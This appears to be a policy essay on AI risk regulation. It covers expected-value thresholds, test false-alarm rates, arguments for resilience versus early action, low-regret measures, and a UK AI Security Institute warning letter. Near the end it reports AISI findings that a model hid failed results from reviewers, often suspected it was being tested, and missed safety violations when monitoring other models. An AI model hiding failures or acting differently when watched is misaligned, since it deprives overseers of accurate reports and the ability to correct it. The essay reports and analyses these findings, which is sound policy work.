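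Newer proposals also have measurement problems. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, describes OpenAI's plan for limits based on perplexity and other tests. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's perplexity figures, and the plan doesn't specify who would enforce the limits. Amodei wants the US government to be able to halt models that are too powerful to contain. Pankit Desai, who runs a cybersecurity company, replies in Business Standard's *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation* that officials can't enforce such a threshold until someone develops the measures for it.

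Another of Amodei's ideas avoids this difficulty by requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. An inspector would need to know only when the company finished the model, and the restriction would end automatically. But the wait would delay harmless models for as long as dangerous ones.

### Comparing the cost with the avoidable loss

The simplest rule for acting on a forecast compares the expected benefit with the cost. If p is the probability of the harm, L is the part of the loss that the action would avoid, and C is the cost of acting, the government should act when

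p × L > C

Suppose that monitoring hospital networks for a year costs £30 million. A wave of attacks would cost £500 million, and monitoring would prevent 40% of that, or £200 million. Monitoring is worth paying for if the chance of the attacks is above 15% (30 / 200). Officials who mistakenly used the whole £500 million would set the threshold at 6%, which is too low because monitoring can't prevent the other £300 million of losses.

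The rule leaves out the option of waiting. Suppose the forecast is 20%, and at that level monitoring is worth £10 million more than it costs. A new test in three months will move the forecast to either 35% or 5%, with equal chances. If the government waits and pays for monitoring only if the forecast rises, it gains £40 million half the time and spends nothing otherwise, for an average gain of £20 million. Waiting is better if the delay causes less than £10 million in avoidable damage. The delay may cause far more than that if hospitals need a year to set up the monitoring.

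### False alarms

Tests also make mistakes. Suppose that 5% of new open-weight models could mount such attacks, and that AISI's test flags 80% of them but also 10% of the harmless ones. For every 1,000 models, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | 40 | 10 |
| Harmless models | 95 | 855 |

Only 40 of the 135 warnings, or about 30%, are right, because harmless models are much more common than dangerous ones. If every dangerous model led to the attacks in the example, the expected avoidable loss after a warning would be about £59 million. That justifies monitoring at £30 million, but not disconnecting hospitals from outside networks for several weeks if this costs £150 million and avoids the same £200 million loss. If only half of the dangerous models led to attacks, the expected avoidable loss would be just under £30 million, slightly less than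 the cost of monitoring.

The government could start monitoring at the first warning and wait for a second before the disconnection. If another test has the same error rates, and its errors are independent of the first test's, two warnings in a row are right about 77% of the time, which is barely enough to justify the £150 million. But requiring two warnings misses 18 of the 50 dangerous models, instead of ten with one warning. And if both tests use the same simulated network, a fault in the network could cause errors in both, so the second warning would add much less evidence.

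Nobody knows what share of models are dangerous. About 7% of warnings would be correct if the share were 1%, and about 67% if it were 20%.

A model that isn't flagged still has a 1.2% chance of being dangerous. That chance hardly matters if the avoidable loss is £200 million, but if the loss is £20 billion, it would justify about £230 million of precautions. The government would then disconnect the hospitals whether or not the test flagged the model.

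### The case for resilience and response to observed harm

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to basing policy on this kind of multiplication. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that forecasters of human extinction have no past cases to count and no accepted theory to calculate from, so their figures are personal judgements that look like measurements. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. Many measures would pass the cost test at 3% but fail at 0.38%, and nobody will be able to check the accuracy of either forecast before governments have to decide.

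Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) adds reasons to wait. They expect AI's effects to take decades to spread because organisations change slowly, so there will be time to respond. They prefer resilience, meaning measures that limit harm whatever its source, such as faster software updates and better email filters. In their view, restricting powerful models to a few companies would leave defenders with fewer tools and make society depend on those companies never failing.

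In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), Adam Thierer argues more broadly that people should be free to try new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that they will cause serious harm. He reasons that society finds out which problems are real by dealing with them, and that nobody sees the useful products a cautious rule prevented. OpenAI's fear that GPT-2 would be misused is a fair example of a premature one. The company withheld the full model in February 2019, then released it nine months later after finding no strong evidence of misuse of the smaller versions. However, the delay did little harm and was easy to reverse.

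The Trump administration's best argument against limiting AI is that American limits wouldn't bind Chinese developers, so the United States could lose its lead without anyone becoming safer. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that President Trump has made winning the AI race against China a top priority for national and economic security. Trump has also said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, which leaves each decision to one person's judgement.

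David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, makes a more specific objection in Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). He calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large companies can afford the fixed costs of audits and small ones can't. Congress could address this objection by exempting small developers. But safety advocates worry about small models too, particularly those that anyone can download and strip of safeguards.

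### The case for acting before harm appears

Responding to harm after it appears works well when the first cases are small and repairable, but badly when the first serious case is irreversible. California could suspend Cruise's driverless cars after one pedestrian was hurt, whereas no authority can recall an open-weight model after its release. A law may also take two years, during which the length of the tasks that agents can handle could grow by a factor of 11 to 64.

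Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies fully to his figure, but a lower figure can also justify acting early. In a world of eight billion people, the superforecasters' 0.38% amounts to about 30 million expected deaths. A measure that removed a hundredth of that risk would save some 300,000 lives on average.

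By the same calculation, a pause would lose as many lives if it let a careless rival take the lead and raised the risk by a hundredth. The two sides therefore disagree about both the size of the risk and whether a given measure would lower it. That disagreement is a better reason to demand conditional forecasts, which estimate the risk with and without each measure, than to do nothing.

Choosing resilience doesn't remove the need for forecasts either. A hospital can't replace its old scanners in a week, so it has to order new ones before the attacks come. Goemans and colleagues, who support resilience, treat it as an addition to rules for developers rather than a substitute.

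A government can take different approaches to different risks. It can base retraining on observed job losses, as Sarma and colleagues suggest, and still act on forecasts of engineered diseases, where a late response may be useless.

### Measures that both sides might accept

Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are themselves unsure whether slowing AI down would do more good than harm. Writing for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, they look for measures that would be worth taking even if AI never automates much of its own research. Each measure has to meet five conditions:

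- It targets only development that could cause serious and irreversible harm.
- It hardly slows the spread of existing AI, and ideally speeds it up.
- It costs little, or brings clear benefits, even if the feared risks never appear.
- It doesn't put careful companies or countries at a disadvantage.
- It doesn't create a regulator that someone could easily misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies.

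The 23 measures cover transparency, government expertise, risk management, resilience, diplomacy, competition with China, and technology that would let rivals verify each other's compliance with an agreement. Fist and colleagues want companies to publish voluntarily how far they have automated their research. They want Congress to require incident reports, whistleblower protection, and disclosure of how companies manage the risks. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would give developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, including those involving models used internally.

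If slowing down became necessary, they would first define thresholds for dangerous automation of AI research. A company that crossed one would have an incentive to move staff and computing power from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading existing products. This would cost the company less than stopping entirely, so it could be justified at a lower probability of harm.

Narayanan and Kapoor also favour transparency and incident reporting to reduce uncertainty. Sacks might still object to the paperwork, although a duty to report serious incidents costs a small company little if it has none to report. Competition with China is harder to call low-regret. Export controls on chips reduce chipmakers' sales from the first day, and people who hope for an agreement with China may think the controls make one less likely. A measure can also meet all five conditions and still be insufficient.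 If the danger is as near as Hubinger believes, reports and research grants won't be enough, though they would help a government notice this sooner.

### AISI's letter to the prime minister

On 29 November 2026, AISI's directors sent Andy Burnham a four-page warning, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). They told him that nobody knows how to ensure that a model consistently does what its developers intend, and that AI systems could increasingly take over the development of their successors while people became less able to monitor those systems.

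*UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes AISI's main conclusion. They "believe, though remain highly uncertain", that on the current course AI's capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them. This is candid, but it gives no probability or date. People who put the chance at 10% and at 70% could both have signed it, and no later event could prove it wrong. AISI could have added a scorable forecast, such as the chance that its best monitoring method will miss more than half of the planted violations in a fixed test by the end of 2027.

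The warning also expressed less doubt as it spread. The Straits Times reported that Burnham read the whole phrase to MPs. Associated Press softened it to "not certain", and 10 Downing Street's press release left it out and quoted Burnham as saying that the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point".

The evidence for the two halves of the warning differs in quality. AISI relied on the companies' own figures for how much of AI research AI now does, and nobody has independently audited them. OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September at roughly twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. Anthropic estimated that AI led 26% of its research work in August.

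According to Faisal, AISI's tests found that GPT-6.2 Astra hid failed results from reviewers and suspected in 85% of runs that it was being tested. When the model reviewed transcripts for known safety violations, it missed them in 19% of cases, and in 51% when it could also see a record of the reasoning. This drop in performance should concern developers who use such models to check other models.

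Burnham set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs, and asked the companies to be transparent. He also called for a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI, which he hopes the G20 group of large economies will agree to at its summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. AISI is to publish proposed standards before a G20 meeting in Miami in mid-December. 10 Downing Street also listed the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and £500 million for cyber defences and AI testing. Both were under way before AISI sent the letter, so they are weak evidence of the letter's influence.

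The government could not order a developer to hand over a model, stop a training run or delay a release. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* notes that AISI's findings and guidance are not binding. Burnham's Labour Party had promised binding rules for companies developing the most powerful models, but LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) criticised the government for not having introduced a bill more than a year after taking office. In September 2026 a parliamentary letter asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough. That month, after a report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI, the Cabinet Office said the institute continued to work closely with the company.

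Stuart Harvey, who runs a data company, told IT Pro that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating there (*AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*).

Most of what Burnham did was cheap and easy to reverse, which suits such an uncertain warning. A letter without a probability could hardly have justified a costly halt to development. But he didn't say what further evidence would lead him to do more. He could, for instance, announce that if developers twice in one year fail to give AISI a leading model at least two weeks before its release, the government will introduce a bill on compulsory access within 60 days. Ministers could start drafting the bill now to meet that deadline.
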